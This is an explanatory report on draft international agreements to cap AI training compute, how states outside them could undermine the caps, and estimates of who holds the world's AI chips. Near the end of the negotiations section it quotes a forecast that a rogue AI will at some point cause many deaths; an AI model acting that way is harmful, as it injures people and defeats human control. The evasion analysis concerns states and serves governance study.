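# AI Compute Clusters in States Outside Proposed International AI Agreements

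## What draft AI agreements say about states that stay outside

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the computing power used to train artificial intelligence (AI), but no such agreement is in force. The most detailed drafts would mainly require member states to keep training runs below a fixed size and to declare their large groups of AI chips to a common technical body that can inspect the chips.

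A state that joins an agreement is a party, and a state that has not joined or has left is a non-party. Nobody counts a non-party's chips, and no ceiling applies to its training runs. Many non-parties would own too few chips for this to matter. The problem is holdouts, which are non-parties that have, or could get, enough chips to undermine the ceiling.

How much a state outside an agreement could undermine it depends on how far behind that state starts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they explain why a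 deal between the two countries, already hard to reach, would not be enough on its own.

### Chips, clusters and training limits

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one task.

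Developers use clusters because training a model on a single chip would take too long. They train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its output fits the data. Engineers measure the total work in FLOP (floating-point operations), which here means the number of arithmetic steps, not the speed. One H100 chip running at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and sixteen would need two years.

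A training-compute limit caps the computation, measured in FLOP, that a training run may use. It serves as a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is what worries the drafters. Scher and colleagues would rather regulate a model's abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. A developer can estimate computation in advance, and an inspector can check it.

The same practical reasoning favors controlling chips rather than software. Anyone can copy a program or a trained model at almost no cost, and once a developer has published a model's parameters, no government can recall them. Chips are physical, expensive and made in few places. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker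 of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. In an October 2026 commentary in Mint, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. But they argue that to go significantly beyond current frontier models, an evader would have to tie up hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while persuading the world that the chips were being used for something else.

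A limit fixed in FLOP grows looser over time because, on historical trends, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts certain kinds of AI research as well as chips. A non-party would be free of both restrictions and could use its chips more efficiently each year, while the parties' efficiency stayed the same.

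### The MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers argue that artificial superintelligence would lead to human extinction if it were built with anything like present methods. Scher and his co-authors published their draft agreement in November 2025, with a commentary and historical precedents for its articles. They describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

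The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Computation | Rule for parties |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval necessary |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, obtain approval, accept monitoring, use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from exceptions for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

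Developers had already exceeded the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP when the draft appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Many of these are free to download, so the draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training. Parties could stop anyone within their borders from rebuilding the old models on a large scale, though they could not stop people from using them.

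A ban on large training runs requires knowing where they could happen, so parties declare their clusters to the agreement's technical body in a list called the registry. Under Article V, each party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every cluster on its territory with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, move the chips into declared facilities where necessary, and submit the list. The list gives each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where these exist, and the connections between them. Each party then submits an updated list at least every 90 days.

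Several further rules keep the list up to date. A party that wants to move AI chips, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. An owner may keep a smaller set of chips outside the declared facilities, but may not link several such sets or rotate them between sites to escape monitoring. Listing a cluster does not change its ownership, and a large private data centre can stay where it is, with inspectors on site.

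The 16-chip cutoff follows from the training thresholds. With realistic but optimistic settings, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone with slightly fewer undeclared chips could therefore easily do a small training run, but a forbidden one would be impractical. The cutoff also excludes almost all hobbyists, since very few own half a million dollars' worth of chips.

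All of this assumes that a government wants to comply, or has at least agreed to let others check. The registry lists only parties' clusters, so it can help find outsiders' clusters only by elimination. If a factory is known to have made chips that appear in no party's register, those chips may be in an outsider's cluster.

An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, governs the agreement. It appoints the head of the technical body, approves short-notice inspections and sets the budget. It acts by consensus, so either country can block any decision, and each can also veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries also have a role in individual training runs. If France were a party and a laboratory in Paris wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve in writing before training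 could begin.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and keeps decisions quick. They allow for more council members and leave the choice to negotiation. Even so, the arrangement makes membership less attractive to a middle-sized AI power, which would accept inspections and a ceiling while two other states decided how high the ceiling should be. The draft's commentary acknowledges that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economic and military resources, will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. Britain, France and Russia would have obvious reasons to bargain for a council seat before joining.

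Under Article I of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only parties have the right to own or operate AI chips that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Each party agrees to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to prevent non-party states from developing it. In practice, parties would refuse to sell chips to these states unless an exception is made, then impose sanctions and, if these fail, take what the draft calls protective actions, up to military force. The measures are this severe because Scher and colleagues do not think the world would survive even one superintelligence built by a non-signatory. By contrast, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has survived the arsenals of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, and of North Korea, which left.

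Under a definition in Article II of the draft, parties assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims to create superintelligence. The wording makes no exception for non-parties, although one could object that a state cannot violate limits it never accepted. On a plain reading, parties would assume this of a non-party that trained a commercial chatbot on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, just as they would of one that openly pursued superintelligence.

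### Other proposals, from 2023 to 2026

Two of the MIRI draft's predecessors date from 2023, when proposals for a global AI agency first drew wide political attention. They are now mainly of historical interest.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a treaty open to all states. Parties would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. They would themselves report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, and would negotiate later about an agency to verify the reports. None of the treaty's fourteen articles is about non-parties. The closest provision is a duty to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. MIRI chose the same 10²⁴ ceiling two years later, although the two texts count operations in different number formats. If algorithms did improve threefold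 each year, a run of that size at the end of 2025 achieved what had taken about nine times as much computation at the end of 2023.

In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a system called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would examine whether a state regulates civilian AI to an agreed standard, and would certify the state rather than individual companies. The model comes from civil aviation, where an international body audits national regulators. Any state could seek a certificate. States in the system would refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions and restrict chip exports to them, which would put commercial pressure on outsiders from the start.

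Haydn Belfield's 2025 Secure Chips Agreement keeps certification but focuses on hardware. He describes it as a counterpart to the NPT for advanced chips. A state could import these chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, and access to chips would be the main incentive to join. The agreement would build on existing export controls, so the United States and its allies would be its natural founders, but any state that met the standard could join.

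The conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 is milder than MIRI's. It would allow developers to train above a set amount of computation, subject to audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and her co-authors treat states outside the treaty as a matter of incentives, which they say any agreement needs along with auditing and verification.

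The most recent proposal appeared in November 2026 in the online law journal *Just Security*. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Their argument starts from the relation between the two leading powers, so even if it is sound, it does not settle how a third state would behave once both had slowed down.

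### Why a treaty cannot simply bind outsiders

None of these proposals extends its limit to every state, because a basic rule of international law stands in the way. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party state without that state's consent. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the Convention's content as customary law.

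If the United States, China and a hundred other states agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a state outside the agreement could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP without breaching it. That state would not have to provide a register, and inspectors would have no right to enter its data centres. Its legal position would be the same however many states joined, though its political position might change.

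Parties can regulate their own conduct towards a state that stays outside. They can refuse to sell it chips, impose charges on its exports, offer it benefits if it joins, or promise not to hinder one another when one of them applies pressure. Article I of the MIRI draft contains a promise not to hinder. Formally, parties owe all of these duties to each other. An agreement among them cannot legalize an act against a non-party, such as an armed attack, that international law otherwise forbids.

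Under the Vienna Convention, a state can be bound by a treaty obligation without joining the treaty if it expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Something similar may be needed for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and whose disputed status would complicate ordinary membership. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and that it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest the same solution for chips. This works only if the outside state agrees to be bound, so it would not cover states that refuse.

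The UN Security Council is the other exception. All UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and in 2004 the Council used this power to require every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI training would bind states outside an AI agreement. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so this method is of little use against those five or the states they protect.

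### Negotiations in late 2026

No diplomatic negotiations have come close to what these drafts propose. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed working toward the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The contacts between Washington and Beijing during 2026 could be read as a first step of that kind, although neither government has described them that way.

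China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after the meeting the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The presidents also agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

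US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. They do not include a ceiling on training or a register of chips.

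After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the more general Chinese account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both versions concern how the two armed forces use AI, or how they talk about it, and neither places any obligation on third states.

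The United States and China remain opponents on access to advanced AI chips, the most important matter in the drafts. The United States currently keeps chips from China, and Bessent said in the same interview that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Under the MIRI draft, both governments would sit on the council that supervises the chip trade and would jointly keep chips from outsiders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that the meeting left unresolved. The presidents expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

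Trump has also rejected a binding regime in general terms, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has spoken for international cooperation and open-source AI. His position is more favorable to multilateral institutions than Trump's, but it is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on training.

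Some who want a deal doubt that it will be a treaty. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the American firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist. He expects that a rogue AI will at some point cause many deaths and that Trump will then approach Xi directly. This forecast may well be wrong, but if it came true, the resulting agreement would start with two parties, leaving every other state outside it.

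A separate effort could leave the two leading powers, the United States and China, outside. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the European Union to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They hope a common agenda will be ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Members of such a coalition could deny companies access to their customers, but they would have few of the chips.

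## Who holds the world's AI chips

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI computing capacity, or compute, has gone there, about 10 percent to China, and the remaining 18 percent to all other states combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI.

These shares are estimates, because there is no public register of AI chips and companies do not consistently disclose how many they sell or buy. Researchers work from sales figures, customs records and reports of individual data centres, which measure different things. Published estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 15 percent. If China did not join an agreement, the amount of Chinese compute outside it would be three times as large under the highest estimate as under the lowest.

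### The world stock

At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equal to roughly 20 million H100s. This total follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's capacity. It is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier count of more than 15 million, published on 8 January 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The chips in that earlier count needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes.

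The total is the sum of estimated deliveries by five large chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each has delivered from the designers' revenue, chip prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of the estimates for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed the most, and least confident about Amazon.

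To add up different chips, Epoch AI compares their rated top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI. Google's TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Two chips with the same rated speed can perform quite differently in practice if one has less memory or poorer software.

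The count also includes chips that are not running, because delivered chips can wait weeks or months before going into service and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. Neither simplification changes national shares much unless it affects one country more than others. The omission of chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors is more serious, and it occurs because Huawei is the only Chinese designer among the five counted.

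### Shares by location

Epoch AI's figure of 72 percent for the United States comes from a database of chip imports that it launched on 27 October 2026 and updated on 12 November. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most chips have to cross a border before anyone can use them. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where they went, then adds the chips that China makes for itself, which do not appear in import records.

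The American share of each year's new supply was between 60 and 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduced Epoch AI's results. Because the industry delivers more compute each year than the year before, recent deliveries make up most of the stock. If the American share of new supply stays at its 2026 level, the cumulative American share will rise from 72 percent towards 78.

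China has received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, but these supply only about 10 percent of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

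If China joined an agreement like the MIRI draft, which sets its registration cutoff in H100-equivalents, this difference would mean that inspectors there had to account for about twice as many chips as inspectors elsewhere to cover the same capacity.

### Shares by owner

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners held.

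The 71 percent and the 72 percent above don't confirm each other, because one measures who owns the chips and the other measures where they are. The ownership figure covers only five companies, and other American firms, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave, own chips too. The five also have data centres abroad. American companies therefore probably own a larger share of the world's chips than the United States has on its territory.

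Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership by starting from counts of chip sales and dividing each designer's chips among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Where a buyer's share is uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different values and reports the median. A significant minority of the chips is listed under "Other", so the figures cannot show how much compute is owned by companies from, say, Japan or Saudi Arabia.

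The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Counting chips by owner is convenient for a registry, because a government can reach most of the world's AI compute by regulating a handful of cloud companies instead of approaching each developer. It is less helpful for judging what a particular country's developers can do, and the Chinese figures are the clearest example.

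### Why estimates for China differ

Estimates of China's share differ mostly because researchers count different things. The table compares three estimates against a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases by Chinese companies, to the end of 2025 | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| All chips in China, smuggled ones included, to the end of 2025 | about 2 million | about 10% |
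| All chips in China and those that Chinese users rent abroad, April 2026 | about 2.8 million | about 14% |

The lowest estimate is Epoch AI's ownership figure, which leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The middle estimate, about 2 million H100-equivalents, is based on Epoch AI's median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Adding the smuggled chips to the official purchases gives about 1.7 million, a small difference given how uncertain both numbers are.

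The highest estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. One writer added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or used remotely. Another, working separately, worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude, because little is known about smuggling and remote use.

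At the time, ChinaTalk thought that more than a third of this compute was rented abroad. That would have left at most 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China, or about 9 percent of the world stock, close to the 10 percent in Epoch AI's import data. The two estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's unit and some of its data, but they make 10 percent a reasonable figure for compute located in China.

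In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to revise the estimated rented share of China's compute to about a fifth. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the ones useful for training the most advanced models, the estimated share was a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese developers thus depend on foreign data centres more for large training runs than for AI work in general. If 1.2 million is close to the whole rented pool, as the article implies, China's total would be around 6 million.

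Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is on the Indonesian island of Batam. From January to October 2026, sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk infers that the tenants are Chinese, and it calls its own numbers illustrative.

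An estimate based on imports counts these chips as Malaysian, although Chinese developers probably use them. Whether to count them as Chinese depends on which countries join the agreement. If Malaysia joined and China did not, the registry would include the Johor sites, and Malaysia could stop renting them to Chinese companies. If neither joined, Chinese developers could keep using the chips, and 14 percent would be a better estimate than 10 percent.

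### Where the 75/15/5 split comes from

Many articles and policy papers still put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which compiled a database of AI supercomputers, meaning large compute clusters, and added up their capacity by country.

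The database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity of such machines. Its country shares may be inaccurate, since there is little reason to expect the missing machines to resemble the included ones. Companies publicize new data centres much more in some countries than in others. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted later data from the same project up to July 2025, advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

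The split is also old for such a fast-growing industry. Pilz and colleagues published their study in April 2025, and if the stock of compute has doubled about every nine months since then, more than three quarters of the compute in place in November 2026 was added after that.

The older estimate of China's share, 15 percent, comes from a sample of large clusters, while the current estimate of 10 percent comes from trade and production data. The difference between them therefore does not measure how far China's share has fallen. Part of the difference may be a real decline, since Epoch AI finds that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

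Pilz and colleagues warned that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many machines are available through cloud services. People who repeat their geographic split usually omit this warning.

### The other 18 percent

States other than the United States and China had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if the 18 percent applies to the stock at that date. How this capacity was divided among those states is much less certain. Pilz and colleagues found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in traditional supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI supercomputers. India has many clusters but little total capacity, according to Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a Croatian summary of Epoch AI data. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have few clusters, but those are extremely powerful.

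Some of these numbers mix existing data centres with planned ones. Mreža lists clusters equal to 79 million H100s in ten leading countries, including 39.7 million in the United States. The total is about four times the world stock at the end of 2025, so it presumably includes sites that companies have announced but not built. Planned sites cannot train anything yet, and companies often delay, shrink or cancel them.

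Announced plans can indicate which states might become holdouts. In Mreža's count, the United States has only half of planned capacity, well below its 72 percent share of the chips supplied so far. If companies build what they have announced, the United States could lose part of its lead to other countries on the list. However, these lists contain little information about China. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters up to 2030 for lack of information. If China's plans are missing, every other country's share of planned capacity is overstated.

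The shares of AI chips held by states other than the two leading powers also depend heavily on US licensing decisions. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for permission to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a congressional disclosure that ChinaTalk cites. The US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so approval would have added nearly a third to the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that these states together had at the end of 2025.

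### Three possible memberships

The share of compute outside an agreement depends mostly on whether the United States joins, and then on whether China does. The table uses Epoch AI's import-based shares, which are 72 percent for the United States, 10 percent for China and 18 percent for all other states. It assumes that the other states joining the two larger agreements hold four fifths of that 18 percent. A coalition of middle powers would probably attract fewer of these states, so the table assumes that those joining it hold half of the 18 percent. These fractions are illustrative, since nobody knows which states would join.

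| Parties | Share left outside | Result | H100-equivalents outside, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China and most others | 18% × 1/5 | 3.6% | 0.7 million |
| United States and most others, without China | 10% + (18% × 1/5) | 13.6% | 2.7 million |
| Middle powers, without the United States or China | 72% + 10% + (18% × 1/2) | 91% | 18.2 million |

The result for the largest agreement is the most sensitive to the assumption about other states. If only the United States and China joined, 18 percent of the world's compute, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, would be outside the agreement, five times as much as in the table.

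The distribution of the outside chips also matters. If 700,000 H100-equivalents were spread over fifty states, each would have an average of 14,000, whereas a single government could use all of them if they were in one state. Growth in Johor and Batam during ten months of 2026 was about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Even if an agreement included both leading powers and nearly every other state, all the chips outside it could therefore be in one or two places.

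If China did not join an agreement, it would hold most of the compute outside it, and China is a capable state with its own AI developers and chip industry. Even if every other state joined, the share of compute outside the agreement would fall only from 13.6 to 10 percent. The parties would still have some influence over China's supply, because Chinese developers rent compute in party states. ChinaTalk estimated in November that this rented compute could be as much as a fifth of what China uses.

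A coalition of middle powers could not cap most of the world's AI training even if every state except the United States and China joined, because at least 82 percent of compute would remain outside it. The coalition that LaForge and Orr propose would cover even less, since they name neither the Gulf states nor Malaysia as members. American companies also own some of the compute in the member states.

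Newer figures would change the table only slightly. If the United States had 78 percent, as in the first half of 2026, and China stayed at 10, all other states would have 12 percent. The shares left outside would then be 2.4, 12.4 and 94 percent. Based on the import data, the case for an agreement between the two leading powers thus grows stronger each year, at least as long as the United States keeps so many of the chips in the country.

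### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

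Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over one year. This replaces a faster estimate from the beginning of 2026, in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, of about 3.3-fold growth per year since 2022. The earlier estimate's period included the surge of 2023. *AI chips* also reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half of all the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

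When new supply grows by a constant factor each year, the total stock soon grows at nearly the same rate, because the latest deliveries exceed all earlier ones combined. The next table starts with a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, multiplies it by 2.5 each year, and then applies the share held outside each of the two larger agreements.

| End of year | World stock | 3.6% outside (China a party) | 13.6% outside (China not a party) |
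|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 0.7 million | 2.7 million |
| 2026 | 50 million | 1.8 million | 6.8 million |
| 2027 | 125 million | 4.5 million | 17 million |
| 2028 | 313 million | 11 million | 43 million |

These figures are extrapolations, and the later rows are doubtful. Shortages of electricity, factory capacity or money could slow growth well before 2028. An agreement would also slow the growth of the outside stock if its parties stopped selling chips to outsiders. The table is most useful for estimating the effect of delay. If governments concluded the largest agreement at the end of 2027 instead of 2025, with the same parties, about six times as much compute would be outside it.

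Even a perfectly effective supply ban would reduce an outside state's share of the world's AI chips without reducing the computing power it already had. If a state had 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and never acquired another chip, its share of the projected stock would fall from 3.6 percent to about 0.6 percent by the end of 2027. But the draft agreements set training ceilings as absolute numbers of operations, so the state could exceed them as easily as before for as long as its chips lasted.

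## How much unregistered compute would defeat a limit

The number of chips a state needs to exceed a training ceiling follows from a short formula:

N = F / (r × u × T)

N is the number of chips, F is the size of the training run in FLOP, and r is the rated speed of one chip. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of that speed a chip reaches in practice, and T is the time the developer allows for the run.

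Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. One H100 then performs about 8.5×10¹⁹ operations a day, so finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days would take about 390 chips. These would cost roughly $12 million at 2025 prices, which almost any government and many companies could afford.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling. The MIRI draft's is the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors proposed 10²⁵, while Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti each proposed 10²⁷. The table applies the formula to these ceilings and, for comparison, to 10²⁶.

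| Size of run | Proposed as a ceiling by | Chips to finish in 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and co-authors | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | (for comparison) | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti and co-authors | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

These numbers are small compared with the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A state with 1 percent of them would have 150,000 and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. The risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share, as Scher and colleagues also argue.

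A registry that covers only parties therefore cannot support any of these ceilings by itself. Even if the United States, China and most other states joined, about 700,000 H100-equivalents could remain outside it. In a single cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 minutes and one of 10²⁷ in 17 days. If they were split evenly among fifty states, each state would have 14,000 and could reach 10²⁴ in 20 hours and 10²⁶ in 12 weeks.

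F is the least certain input, because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling for this reason. The Mint commentary's figure of hundreds of thousands of chips is much higher because it concerns models significantly beyond the current frontier. In a year, 200,000 chips would perform about 6×10²⁷ operations, 6,000 times the MIRI ceiling.

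### What the formula leaves out

The number of chips needed, N, is inversely proportional to chip speed and utilisation. A developer who trained in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would need about 975 chips instead of 390. This would greatly increase the developer's costs but hardly change how many states could break the limit.

The formula also assumes that the chips are well networked. During training, chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model's parameters, and a slow connection leaves them idle. A state with 13,000 chips spread across dozens of universities would therefore train a model more slowly than a state with the same chips in one cluster.

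Developers are getting better at working around this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres. They consider a state that splits a run needing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They argue that a government determined to evade an agreement could pay for this even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. If the extra cost went on extra chips, the 13,000 in the table would become about 17,000.

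*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but these models had at most 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Poor networking makes a large training run slower and more expensive, though this is less of a problem for a government that can lay cables between its own data centres than for a start-up.

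Skilled people may be scarcer than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Many states could buy 390 chips, but far fewer could hire a team able to train a leading model on 13,000, and the formula does not account for staff skill.

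### How better algorithms lower the number

The formula gives the number of chips needed for a training run of fixed size, but as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

At this rate, 390 chips could break the MIRI ceiling in a month today, but training an equally capable model in that time would take only 130 chips after one year, 43 after two and 14 after three. Fourteen is below the draft's 16-chip cutoff for registration, so even someone in a party state could then train such a model on chips that nobody had to declare. The run would still be illegal without approval, since it would use about 3.7×10²² FLOP, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

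A holdout declares nothing anyway, so for it the change affects cost and visibility. Fourteen H100s cost about $450,000 at 2025 prices. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys also grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, the same computation would cost around $200,000 after three years.

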